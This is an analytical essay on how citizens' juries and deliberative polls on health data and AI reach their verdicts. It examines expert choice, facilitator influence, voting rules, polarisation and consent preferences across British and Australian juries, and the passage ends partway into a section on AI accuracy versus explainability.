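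Outsiders often cannot judge how well a panel handled the choice of experts. Roberts (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, reports that there is no detailed public account of how organisers choose experts or the people who oversee them. Organisers could help by publishing a list of everyone they considered, with the reasons for each choice.

### What research on experts has found

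The wind-farm interviews suggest that experts are poor judges of each other and of juries. All the witnesses considered their own evidence sound and criticised other people's. Several worried that charisma would win jurors over, and four doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available. But the researchers who watched the sessions found that jurors mostly asked questions to fill gaps in their knowledge, then tried to work out why the experts disagreed. All the witnesses disliked having one speaker for and one against, and most thought this format too simple for an issue with more than two sides. The same objection applies to a data jury that sets one researcher against one privacy campaigner.

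These observations of three juries can't show whether different experts would have changed the conclusions. Roberts and colleagues cite research which found that information influences participants' opinions more than anything else in a mini-public. In the New Haven experiment, however, the briefing alone did not change views on tax sharing. If information matters most, the choice of witnesses could be the organisers' most powerful decision after the charge.

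Experiments on how the choice of expert witnesses affects verdicts are hard to find. Roberts and colleagues cite a review that found little experimentation with how mini-publics present evidence, and Drury (2021), in *Deliberative Quality and Expertise*, describes the role of expert witnesses as an open question. The American trial on medical evidence that Gastil describes tested the value of having experts, but did not give similar groups different experts.

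The Australian juries allow a limited comparison of different expert witnesses, although they weren't designed for it. Sydney and Melbourne had different speakers on patients' concerns, and Melbourne had a second speaker on ethics. The two juries made broadly similar recommendations, but the talks covered the same topics and the speakers who differed came from the same research team.

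## How facilitation, group dynamics and voting rules affect the result

After hearing the witnesses, jurors have to turn days of evidence and discussion into votes and a written report. Facilitators run this stage. The organisers of the 2017 juries told their facilitators not to favour any position, but someone still had to decide who sat together, which comments meant the same thing, how many reasons went into the report and what counted as a majority.

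### From small groups to a written report

In 2017, jurors discussed each set of examples in small groups whose members changed. They then filled in a private questionnaire about which way they were leaning and why. On the last day they suggested reasons for and against, and the facilitator merged similar ones into a single list. Each juror had three votes and could give at most two to any one reason. As in 2016, the main facilitator drafted the report on a screen with the jurors. According to Tully and colleagues, the jurors then received a copy for final changes.

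A neutral facilitator can influence the result at any of these stages, starting with the warm-up. The first group exercise in 2017 was about allocating ambulance services, and jurors later judged a project that used ambulance data to help paramedics recognise strokes. The exercise can't have had much to do with that project's success, because 30 of the 36 jurors accepted it before the juries began. A similar exercise might have increased support for a more divisive proposal.

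Merging reasons affects their ranking. The Manchester jury's second-ranked drawback of the planned projects, with 11 votes, combined the worry that the findings would stigmatise some communities with the worry that resources would go to some areas at the expense of others. A juror could vote for it because of either worry. If the facilitator had listed them separately and the votes had split evenly, neither would have had more than six, and another drawback might have come second.

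The two juries are also harder to compare because Tully and colleagues list two reasons under each heading for Manchester and three for York. Manchester's two listed drawbacks of the planned projects received 24 of the jury's 54 votes, so most of the votes went to reasons they don't list. York's fear that doctors would rely too much on technology, for example, is missing from Manchester's listed drawbacks of the commercial examples. It could have received nine votes there and still been left out, because the last drawback listed had ten.

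The vote totals also don't show how many jurors held each view. Each jury gave 25 votes to the worry about company profits, and those votes could have come from anywhere from 13 to all 18 of its jurors.

Editing on a screen gives jurors a chance to object, and the 2021 organisers also tried to stay close to what jurors had said. According to NIHR ARC-GM, the first 2021 report was built from statements the jurors had prepared together, and they were given a draft to review. But objecting to a sentence takes more effort than accepting it, which may be why both 2016 reports contain an identical sentence.

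### What counts as a yes

Whether the two 2017 juries agreed on the more divisive projects depends on the approval rule and how it treats unsure jurors. The table applies three reasonable rules to the closing questionnaires. On the frailty project, Manchester had 9 jurors in favour, 6 against and 3 unsure, while York had 13, 2 and 3. On planning for emergency department demand, Manchester had 10, 5 and 3, and York had 13, 4 and 1.

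| Rule for approval | Frailty: Manchester, York | Emergency demand: Manchester, York |
|---|---|---|
| More in favour than against | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| More than half of all 18 jurors | No, yes | Yes, yes |
| At least two-thirds of all 18 jurors | No, yes | No, yes |

The juries agree on both projects under the most lenient rule but on neither under the strictest. On the other six examples, they agree under all three rules. A sponsor who wants to know whether a verdict is repeatable should therefore set the rule before anyone votes, or the choice of rule could determine whether the verdict appears repeatable.

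The jurors answered these questionnaires privately online, which protected those who disagreed with the rest of the room from having to raise a hand or explain themselves. They had no such protection when the whole jury settled the wording of the written reasons together.

### When a moderator takes sides

The clearest evidence that a moderator can change a vote comes from a politics course at Yale University. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe how 107 students voted on their coursework and exams in autumn 2007. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and the majority's choice bound the whole class.

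The researchers randomly divided students into 24 groups of four to six within their usual class times. Each group discussed the written work for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. The moderators were graduate students who read from randomly assigned scripts. Neutral moderators introduced the options and kept time. Partisan moderators made three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could nod or shake their heads while students spoke. The table shows support for the less popular option on each question.

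| Moderator's script | Students | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One long paper and one short, instead of three short** | | | |
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| For this option | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| For the alternative | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| **One final exam on everything, instead of a midterm and a final** | | | |
| Neutral | 49 | 5 | 3 |
| For this option | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| For the alternative | 31 | 4 | 0 |

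The long paper won 17 per cent of the vote with a neutral moderator and 37.5 per cent with one who argued for it. The difference is 20.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to 41. That interval is too narrow because it treats the students as independent, when each group shared a moderator and a conversation. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would widen it to include zero.

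An estimate that adjusts for what students wanted beforehand is more secure. It puts the effect at 23 points, with a *t*-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.4. Values above about 2 count as statistically significant, and this result would remain significant with a correlation of 0.3. The experiment is good evidence that moderators can sway a vote, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

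It is also unclear how much of the effect was deference, because the experiment combined endorsement with argument. The script for the long paper included the point that students could use their short paper as a draft, so they would need only one set of ideas. The professor had already given the class the information behind the scripts, but any student who had missed this point had a good reason to switch.

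A turn-taking rule that favoured neither option may have mattered nearly as much. In randomly chosen groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak, and the moderator limited the length of each turn. In the discussion of written work, this raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, whichever script the moderator used. It had no clear effect on the exam vote, perhaps because the minority was too small to benefit. Facilitators of citizens' juries often use rules like this to make discussion fair, and doing so may also help minority views.

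The British facilitators were not supposed to argue for anything, so the Yale results show the effect of breaking that rule. Spada and Vreeland also review an experiment, by some of the New Haven researchers, that is closer to normal practice. It compared active and passive moderators, all of whom kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust difference in participants' policy views.

By contrast, moderators had a large effect in a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the organisers randomly chose local leaders and officials to moderate discussions of the country's economic priorities. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' answers, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own. Together these results suggest that a facilitator's opinions threaten a verdict more than their style does, though a jury's facilitators spend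 far more time with people than the moderators at Yale did.

### Do groups talk themselves into extremes?

Participants also influence each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when people who already lean one way talk to each other, they tend to lean further that way, an effect called *group polarisation*. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, of which about half reported an increase in polarisation and half a decrease.

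Researchers also use "polarisation" to mean opinions spreading further apart, which causes some of the confusion. A jury that moves from mild to strong opposition has polarised in Sunstein's sense, even if its members end up closer together.

Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people decided how to divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The researchers varied whether groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether the decision had to be unanimous or was the median of members' choices. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards standards of fairness rather than extremes.

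The 2017 Manchester jury began by opposing the health club proposal by nine to five, with four unsure, and ended by rejecting it unanimously, as group polarisation would predict. But support for the frailty project, which nearly all the same jurors had initially favoured, fell by almost half. The jurors heard witnesses in between, so neither change is due to discussion alone, but the fall in support shows that the jury did more than amplify its first impressions.

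Spada and Vreeland suggest that moderators could explain why laboratory groups, which usually have none, often polarise while deliberative polls do not. Professional moderators often have training in conflict resolution and want people to have a pleasant time, so they may steer a group towards agreement without meaning to. If so, the facilitator's preference for harmony accounts for some of the agreement in a jury's report.

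### How opinions mix

Goyal and colleagues examined two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on the "metaverse", had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. In both, a separate group answered the surveys twice without taking part in the deliberation.

The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changes who is more favourable than whom. Take every pair of participants and compare their answers before and after. If *C* is the number of pairs who stay in the same order and *D* the number who swap, then

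τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

This measure, called Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if nobody changes places, even if everyone becomes more favourable. In 2022 the median across the 71 questions was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for those who only answered surveys. This means that about 38 in every 100 pairs of people swapped places with deliberation, and about 35 without it. The difference appeared on 69 of the 71 questions, and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

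Goyal and colleagues suggest that this extra mixing may be a sign of people reconsidering their views instead of drifting together. That is plausible, but most of the swapping also occurred among people who only filled in a form twice, so much of it must be ordinary inconsistency in survey answers. This comparison group also received no briefing materials and heard no experts, so discussion may not have caused the difference.

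The effect of deliberation on disagreement seems to depend heavily on the topic. In 2022, participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 questions and less spread out on 43. Among people who only answered the surveys, opinions became more spread out on just two. In 2023, disagreement among participants grew on only four of 44 questions.

### Who speaks and who gets their way

Critics of deliberation worry more about confident, educated people dominating the discussion than about extremes. Organisers can recruit a jury that resembles the public and still get a verdict that reflects the views of whoever talked most.

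In May 2021, a deliberative poll called *Shaping Our Future* brought together 664 young Americans, mostly students, to discuss electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality. They met in 60 small online groups on the first day and 56 on the second. Men who spoke did so for 34 per cent longer than other participants on the first day and 54 per cent longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White participants and those with a degree also spoke for longer. People with less education than those studying for a bachelor's degree had almost four times the odds of saying nothing on the first day.

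Members who spoke for longer did not reliably have more influence. The starting opinions of the most vocal members predicted how others changed on only two of the eight proposals. Others moved towards those opinions on ranked-choice voting and away from them on giving vulnerable communities priority in a climate programme. Across groups and proposals, a group's average opinion moved towards the starting opinion of its more advantaged members in between 48 and 58 per cent of cases, depending on the definition of advantage, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

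However, changes in opinion did correlate with what people said. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the same event as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Rooms whose statements averaged one point higher moved about 1.6 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who said nothing on the topic, the figure was about 1.2. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their point with examples or experiences, but not when they raised something new.

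These findings are compatible. The most vocal members' original opinions may be a poor guide to what they said after reading the briefing, and others may have responded to the reasons rather than the person. But arguments were not randomly assigned to rooms. If the briefing had already made most people in a room more favourable, they would have argued in favour and recorded a favourable shift even if the discussion had persuaded no one.

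Voting rules can also affect who speaks. Spada and Vreeland cite research by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, who found that women had much less voice than men in deliberation unless the group included many women, or included few but had to decide unanimously. Each of the 2017 juries had nine women among its 18 jurors, so this imbalance was probably less of a risk than in a group with only two or three women. A third of the jurors had low or no qualifications, but whether they spoke less is harder to judge because the organisers published no record of how long each person spoke.

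### What jurors noticed

Few jurors thought the facilitators had tried to influence them. In 2021, none of the 53 jurors did. In 2017, 17 of the 18 Manchester jurors answered "not at all" to the same question, and one said "sometimes". In York, 15 said "not at all", two said "perhaps occasionally", and one answer is missing.

These ratings are good evidence against open advocacy, because the organisers asked about it directly and jurors answered in private. They are weaker evidence against quieter influence. At Yale, some moderators were arguing for one side, but no student objected in the anonymous evaluations or in person. A juror who watches a facilitator combine two similar reasons will probably see it as tidying up, even if it changes which reason comes first.

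The sharpest complaint came from a York juror who thought that Connected Health Cities had already made up its mind and had left the "real question", the commercial uses, until people were too tired to challenge it. The jurors spent the second day on the programme's planned projects and did not consider the commercial examples until the third.

Support among York's jurors fell from five votes to one for the fitness app and from four to none for the health clubs. If tiredness had made the jurors generally agreeable, they should have accepted more of everything. Tiredness might still have increased support for the drug company and the sepsis software, whose benefits were easier to see and whose risks took more effort to question. Testing this would require another jury that heard the commercial examples first. In New Haven, changing the order of two local topics did not change which option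 won, but that event lasted only a weekend, which gave people less time to tire than a four-day jury would.

### Why the British juries can't measure the facilitator's effect

Suppose a jury's level of support is the sum of what the informed public thinks (*o*), the effect of the facilitators (*f*), and chance differences in jurors and conversations (*e*). For two juries with the same facilitators, the difference is

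(*o* + *f* + *e*₁) − (*o* + *f* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂.

The facilitators' effect cancels out when the two juries are compared, however large it is. If facilitators had added 20 points to support in both cities, the juries would have agreed just as closely as if they had added nothing. The model assumes that facilitators affect all groups equally. If they affect some groups more than others, their influence would be harder to find.

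Comparing the 2016, 2017 and 2021 sets of juries doesn't help isolate the effect of facilitation, because the questions changed and the same British social enterprise, Citizens Juries c.i.c., worked on all three. Jefferson Center's *Health Record Privacy in the UK* describes it as the Center's British counterpart in 2016, and the two organisations worked together again in 2017. Their shared method makes the sets easier to compare in other ways, but any habit built into that method would appear in all three.

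### Automated moderation

Software can hold facilitation constant across far more groups than any team of people could. The Stanford platform that hosted the Meta events and *Shaping Our Future* puts speakers in a visible queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds and lets the group vote to move on. Every room gets the same moderation, so differences between rooms must come from something else.

The facilitation software's effect cancels out when researchers compare rooms that all use it. But the software isn't obviously fairer than a human facilitator. Speaking time on this platform differed between men and women, and between more and less educated people. Members had to ask for a turn, whereas a human facilitator might have invited the silent ones to speak.

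In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues use a Finnish citizens' parliament of 671 people to measure the effect of automated moderation, comparing human moderators in person, human moderators online and automated moderation online.

People may be reluctant to accept AI facilitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and detecting disruption, and randomly attributed each task to AI or to a human. People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. However, they had only read descriptions of the tasks, most of which were much more complex than managing a speaking queue.

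The reluctance was greater among people who saw AI as risky. If those people turned down invitations, automation would change who took part as well as how they talked. This could be a serious problem for a jury on health data, because people who distrust AI may also be warier of sharing their records. The jury would then lose some of the people most likely to object before its first session.

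## Do juries designed by different people agree about health data?

The British repeat juries shared an organiser and a method, so we can't tell how much either contributed to their agreement. Seven projects in Scotland, England and Australia allow a broader comparison. Between 2017 and 2023 they ran 12 juries with other sponsors, in other places and about other kinds of data, although one, the Brighton jury on doctors' notes, had the same organiser as the British repeat juries.

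Scotland has kept about three million dried blood spots from babies born there since 1965, but has a moratorium on their use in research. *Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot archive* (Cunningham-Burley, McCartney and colleagues, 2022) reports on a jury that was asked whether opening the archive would be in the public interest. *Community perspectives on the benefits and risks of technologically enhanced communicable disease surveillance systems* (Degeling, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes four juries in New South Wales that were given three options for tracking infectious diseases. The most far-reaching option would link the genetic sequences of patients' germs to details such as the patients' treatment, location and social media.

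*Sharing administrative health data with private industry* (Street, Fabrianesi and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries near Sydney, in Parramatta and Wollongong, that considered sharing data with companies that make drugs and medical devices. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* (Kapadi, Turner-Uaandja and colleagues, 2025) describes a Manchester jury that advised RAPID-RT, a study that uses routine hospital data to improve radiotherapy for lung cancer. *Debating Data*, from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, describes the shortest jury, a one-day event in Oxford.

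The table counts the jurors who stayed to the end.

| Jury | Charge | Sponsor | Jurors | Hours | Main verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2017 | Would research on the blood spots be in the public interest, and on what conditions? | University researchers | 18 | 2 days | Yes | Health benefit; ethics approval; independent oversight; opt-out |
| New South Wales, 2018–19 | Keep the current system, add research, or add research and surveillance? | University and public health researchers | 9, 14, 14, 11 | 2 days each | Research: yes in all four. Surveillance: yes in three, no in one | Oversight; security; no private companies |
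| Brighton | Should a GP practice and a mental health trust release doctors' notes for research? | University researchers | 18 | 3 days | Yes, with an opt-out | Suggestions only: inform patients; improve the removal of identifying details |
| Parramatta and Wollongong, 2020 | When may governments share health data with industry for research and development? | University researchers | 19, 20 | 15 hours | Yes | Independent oversight; penalties; companies pay |
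| Oxford, 2020 | Who should use genetic data, scans and tissue images, and how? | An ethics centre and a personalised medicine centre | 20 | 7 hours | Yes | Patient consent; closer oversight of companies |
| RAPID-RT, 2022 | How should patients consent to the study's use of their anonymised data? | The study team | 23 | 2 days | Opt-out | Clear information in several formats |
| Sydney and Melbourne, 2023 | On what conditions, if any, should researchers use GP data? | University researchers | 19, 20 | 19.5 hours | Yes, with an opt-out | Public benefit; notice to patients; security checks; penalties |

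The 19.5 hours for Sydney and Melbourne come from the published timetable, though the abstract of the same paper gives 36.

### Research, oversight and profit

Few jurors opposed research outright. One of the 39 in Parramatta and Wollongong rejected sharing with industry in principle, because he thought data breaches should never happen and current security could not prevent them. One of the 48 who voted in the disease-tracking juries wanted to keep the existing system. In Brighton, nobody voted to withhold either the coded parts of the records or the notes. In Scotland, 17 of the 18 jurors finished with minor concerns or none, and one with major concerns.

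Juries in both countries also wanted an independent body to supervise data users, but they proposed different kinds. The Scottish jurors wanted one that included an ethics committee and could punish misuse. The Parramatta jurors proposed a new agency to handle applications and audits, with an ombudsman for complaints. The Wollongong jurors preferred a paid panel with members from universities, the health department, the community and private industry, though some people would not consider a panel with an industry member independent. In 2023 the Sydney jury required unanimous approval from an ethics committee, while the Melbourne jury accepted ordinary approval but wanted an independent check of data security every six months.

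The juries' views on companies are harder to reconcile. Degeling and colleagues report that all four of their juries rejected any private involvement in the disease-tracking data. Less than a year after the last of those juries, in the same state, 38 of the 39 jurors in Parramatta and Wollongong accepted sharing health data with private industry.

Jurors might reasonably want companies to develop medicines but not to run disease surveillance. The organisers also framed the subject differently. The options for disease tracking did not mention companies, whereas Street and colleagues made companies the main topic. They included only makers of drugs and devices, which excluded insurers and marketing firms, and presented four case studies of how these companies help to improve health. The verdicts could therefore differ because of the purpose, the framing or both.

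The Sydney jury unanimously limited GP data to research on improving health outcomes, but it did not clearly support a ban on research done purely for profit. When the same jurors voted on withholding data where private profit was likely to be the only benefit, one said yes, five said no and 13 were unsure. One juror explained that a company can make more money because it has found a better way to get a treatment to the people who need it. Braunack-Mayer and colleagues describe the jury as allowing research that benefits the private sector only when it serves the public good. That description fits the unanimous recommendation but leaves out how unsure jurors were about enforcing it.

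The Parramatta and Wollongong juries also differed on how much companies should publish. Both wanted companies to pay for data and report all their findings to the oversight body. But all but one of the Parramatta jurors would let a company withhold results from the public if publishing them would harm its commercial interests. The Wollongong jurors wanted results published whenever they were of public interest or concern.

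### How strict consent should be

Most juries that made a clear choice about consent preferred an opt-out. The exceptions were Parramatta, where jurors thought individual consent was unworkable and made no recommendation on it, and Wollongong, where 13 jurors would let the oversight panel waive consent and seven wanted an opt-out. Three years later, juries run by many of the same researchers chose an opt-out for GP records, unanimously in Sydney and with 18 in favour and two unsure in Melbourne.

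Braunack-Mayer and colleagues suggest that people feel more protective of GP records because family doctors know them for years and record details of their home and working lives. This is plausible, but the earlier juries were discussing companies, which people usually trust less than universities, and the effect would have to outweigh that difference. How the discussion went may also have mattered. In Parramatta, a juror asked whether everyone still thought neither opt-in nor opt-out would work, and the facilitator checked that they all agreed. Wollongong's jurors debated the subject at length and stayed divided.

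The kind of data made a difference within a single jury too. In Brighton, eight of the 18 jurors would release coded information about diabetes without giving patients a choice, but only four would do so for the doctors' written notes. Another 12 chose an opt-out for the notes, and two chose an opt-in. The votes were the same for notes about mental health. Of the four jurors who explained the change, two said notes were more sensitive.

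"Opt-out" can also mean very different things to different juries. The Scottish jury wanted parents to be able to withdraw a child's blood spots in the first year, and the child to have another chance at 16. Sydney's jurors wanted new patients to confirm at their first appointment that they knew they could refuse. Most of Melbourne's jurors wanted researchers to show an ethics committee that patients understood they could refuse. A patient who has to sign to say they know they can refuse is almost being asked for permission, although their data will still go to researchers if they do nothing more. Kapadi and colleagues similarly note that an informed opt-out can resemble a simple opt-in. A sponsor who reads only that these juries "supported opt-out" could design something much less demanding than the jurors wanted.

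### Opt-in and refusal

Of these juries, the Oxford event came closest to preferring opt-in. Its four groups agreed that patients should give consent for the use of their health data, but the published verdict doesn't make clear whether they meant opt-in or opt-out, which participants had also discussed. The event cost about a tenth of the usual amount, and its organisers call the results preliminary. Participants had volunteered in response to advertisements and university mailings, and some regularly attended such events. One felt "manipulated" into endorsing data use after hearing about its benefits.

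Before the first talk, 83 per cent of the RAPID-RT jury agreed that a simplified opt-in was appropriate, and 67 per cent agreed that a fully informed one was. By the end, these figures had fallen to 42 and 46 per cent, and 79 per cent agreed with an opt-out. Jurors rated each option separately, so they could approve of several. At least a quarter must have accepted both an opt-out and a fully informed opt-in, because 79 and 46 add up to 125. The result is better evidence that most jurors found an opt-out acceptable than that they rejected opt-in.

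A similar gap separates the Australian juries from the wider public. In *Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector*, a national survey by the team behind the Parramatta and Wollongong juries, 55 per cent of respondents preferred opt-in. Opting out, not needing to know, and refusing to share at all were each chosen by about 13 per cent. Most of those who preferred opt-in wanted to be asked every time.

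The RAPID-RT jurors gave much the same reasons for an opt-out as the 2016 jurors: it would include more people and take less effort. These are good reasons for jurors to change their minds. But the last two talks in the RAPID-RT jury came from a team that had used opt-out consent in a trial with premature babies. Although the talks covered the disadvantages as well as the advantages, a different final speaker might have left jurors thinking more about patients who miss the notice.

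The fourth disease-tracking jury, in eastern Sydney, gave the clearest refusal. Its members supported research but voted seven to four against using the linked data for routine surveillance. Opponents feared a loss of privacy and did not trust Australian governments to run a secure and effective system.

This project also comes close to testing how different evidence affects verdicts. After the first jury, members said they wanted to know more about how researchers link and protect data, so the organisers added a talk on research ethics. After the second, the organisers added a talk on the risks to privacy and data security. The table shows the votes in the order the juries met, except for one juror in Tamworth who voted to keep the existing system.

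| Jury | Added talks | Research only | Research and surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Sydney | None | 0 | 9 |
| Wollongong | Ethics | 4 | 10 |
| Tamworth | Ethics and data security | 5 | 8 |
| Eastern Sydney | Ethics and data security | 7 | 4 |

In the two juries that did not hear the talk on data security, 19 of 23 jurors supported surveillance, compared with 12 of 25 in the two that did. If jurors had decided independently and the talk made no difference, a gap this large would occur 1 or 2 per cent of the time. If we allow for jurors influencing each other, using the same modest correlation of 0.1 as for the British juries earlier, the chance rises to about 8 per cent.

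The evidence may therefore have mattered, but the juries also came from different places, and nobody assigned the talks at random. Tamworth and eastern Sydney reached opposite majorities after hearing the same talks, though with groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about four times in ten. The eastern Sydney jury of 11 did refuse, but its verdict is weak evidence that the area is more opposed to surveillance than Tamworth.

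British jurors have raised a related objection. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) reports the views of citizens' juries held during the pandemic, when ministers were backing vaccine passports. One conclusion was that nobody should use technology to monitor, influence, profile or predict what individuals do. Taken literally, this could rule out the linking of location and social media data that most jurors in western Sydney, Wollongong and Tamworth accepted.

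### Could the organisers have produced the agreement?

The 12 juries were not fully independent of each other. Researchers at the University of Wollongong led eight of them, and Annette Braunack-Mayer co-wrote the papers on all eight. The Brighton jury had the same organisers as the British repeat juries, and the RAPID-RT team followed the Jefferson Center's guidance. The ethicist Søren Holm, a witness in the 2016 and 2017 juries, co-wrote the RAPID-RT paper.

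Most of the sponsors also stood to gain from a favourable verdict. The Scottish researchers wanted to use the blood spots, and the RAPID-RT team needed a consent process for its own study. Two of the four small-group facilitators on the RAPID-RT jury were patients on the study team. The Parramatta and Wollongong study had a co-author who worked for the drug company Amgen and also contributed to the juries. The organisers could not get a privacy advocate to attend, so members of the research team consulted one and presented the privacy side themselves.

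A public body may also want to learn how to persuade people. The NHS England *National engagement on data Cohort 1 Report* describes a large public deliberation meant to show both which policies citizens would accept and how to communicate them. According to NHS England's *Cohort 1 principles of data use and access*, participants' trust increased as they learned more about the possible benefits. The same interests could have led the organisers to choose similar examples and overlook similar objections, though none of this shows that they misled anyone.

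The juries' recommendations also look alike partly because organisers asked about the same things. Both the 2020 and the 2023 Australian juries worked from lists of questions about who should have access, who should oversee it, whether to punish misuse and who should pay, so they were almost certain to make recommendations on oversight and penalties. The jurors still chose the content of those recommendations, including the demand that oversight be independent.

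The way jurors were recruited may have contributed to the agreement between juries. For Parramatta and Wollongong, a research company contacted 3,043 members of a volunteer panel, and 102 expressed interest. The RAPID-RT team recruited cancer patients, carers and people interested in health research. These groups may be more willing than most people to help researchers, although the 2023 Australian jurors were fairly sceptical about sharing GP data before the juries began.

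The wording of the charge explains the support for research less well. Jurors in Parramatta, Wollongong and Oxford had to say when or how others could use data, and the RAPID-RT jurors had to say how patients should consent. But the other eight juries had a clear way to refuse, and they supported research just as strongly. The Scottish organisers asked whether research would be in the public interest at all, Brighton's jurors could vote no, and the disease-tracking juries could keep the existing system. The charges in Sydney and Melbourne included the words "if any".

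Several of the juries also heard from critics of data sharing. In Scotland, jurors heard from a speaker from GeneWatch, a group that monitors genetic technologies, and on the second day from a witness who argued against access. At the end of the first day, ten jurors had no concerns and nine had minor ones. After the more critical second day, eight had none, nine had minor ones and one had major ones. Brighton's jurors heard from a medical confidentiality campaigner and still supported releasing the notes.

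Jurors have also gone against their sponsors. The RAPID-RT team could lawfully have used anonymised data without consent. Half of its jurors would have accepted that, but more supported an opt-out. By the end of the 2017 British juries, nobody approved of sharing data with the health club chain. Connected Health Cities, which commissioned those juries, acknowledged in its report that some people doubted whether its own planned projects would benefit the public.

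Some jurors raised considerations that the organisers had not listed. Members of the Melbourne jury described how governments had abused Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and the whole jury then opened its recommendations by stating that such abuses continue. Sydney's jurors wrote that their group could not speak for the people whom data sharing might harm most, such as victims of domestic violence. These are counterframes in Barisione's sense, because the jurors were judging data sharing by who has reason to distrust the authorities rather than by how much research it would allow. The counterframes led to demands for stronger safeguards, but neither jury withdrew its support for research.

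This is good evidence that the juries weren't simply approving what their sponsors wanted. It is weaker evidence that they would have supported research under a very different design. Suppose that, if public support is robust, a jury has a 95 per cent chance of approving research whoever designs it. If support depends on the framing, suppose the chance is 90 per cent when researchers design the jury and 30 per cent when privacy campaigners do. With these purely illustrative figures, and treating juries as independent, 12 approvals from juries designed by researchers would favour robust support by a factor of only

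(0.95 ÷ 0.90)^12 ≈ 1.9.

A single approval from a jury designed by privacy campaigners would favour it by a factor of about 3.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.30), but none of the 12 juries had a sponsor that campaigns for less data sharing.

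## Juries and deliberative polls on AI

Jurors who discuss AI often have to judge systems that don't exist yet, whereas those who discuss patient records can at least picture the records. The organisers of an AI jury must therefore decide how accurate an imaginary system is, and how well it can explain its decisions, before anyone can vote on it.

### Accuracy or an explanation

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions. The ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each jury met for five days to decide whether AI systems should provide explanations "even if that results in less accurate decisions". Citizens' Juries c.i.c. and the Jefferson Center, which had run the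 2017 repeat juries, ran both to the same design.

The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was an expert system, which follows rules that people have written, so anyone can trace all its reasoning. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It could show which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning, which finds complex patterns in large amounts of data, and gave no explanation. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives their accuracy as 75, 85 and 95 per cent respectively. System B was about as accurate as a human expert.

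The jurors chose a system for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The table shows the combined votes of the 36 jurors, as reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021).

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
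|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | 85% | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | 95% | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

System C won 86 per cent of the vote for strokes and 92 per cent for kidneys, but only 25 per cent for recruitment and 22 per cent for criminal justice. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve.

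The jurors gave sensible reasons for treating the tasks differently. A stroke patient needs a fast, correct diagnosis and can ask questions later. A group in Coventry wrote of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to challenge a biased decision.

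Some jurors also seem to have questioned what the accuracy figures meant outside medicine. A 95 per cent accurate diagnosis is easy to understand because doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a stroke. It is much less clear what a 95 per cent accurate shortlist would be, and jurors pointed out that there may be no single best person for a job. One thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". If jurors trusted the figures less for these tasks, they weren't making the same trade-off in all four scenarios, even though the figures were identical.

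The witnesses also differed between scenarios. For the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. One juror justified a vote on the stroke scenario by citing evidence that patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant might have given equally memorable evidence about wanting to know the reason for the rejection.

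### Where the two juries disagreed

The juries voted similarly on three of the tasks. On recruitment, Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. Only the Coventry vote would have given an employer a clear recommendation.

If the 36 recruitment votes were divided at random into two groups of 18, the groups would differ this much in their support for system B about 2 per cent of the time. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.1 between members of the same jury, as in earlier examples, raises that figure to roughly 10 per cent. A gap this large in at least one of the four votes is more likely still, so chance could easily explain the split. The 36 jurors as a whole were even more divided over criminal justice, but the two juries voted similarly on it.

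### If the trade-off is false

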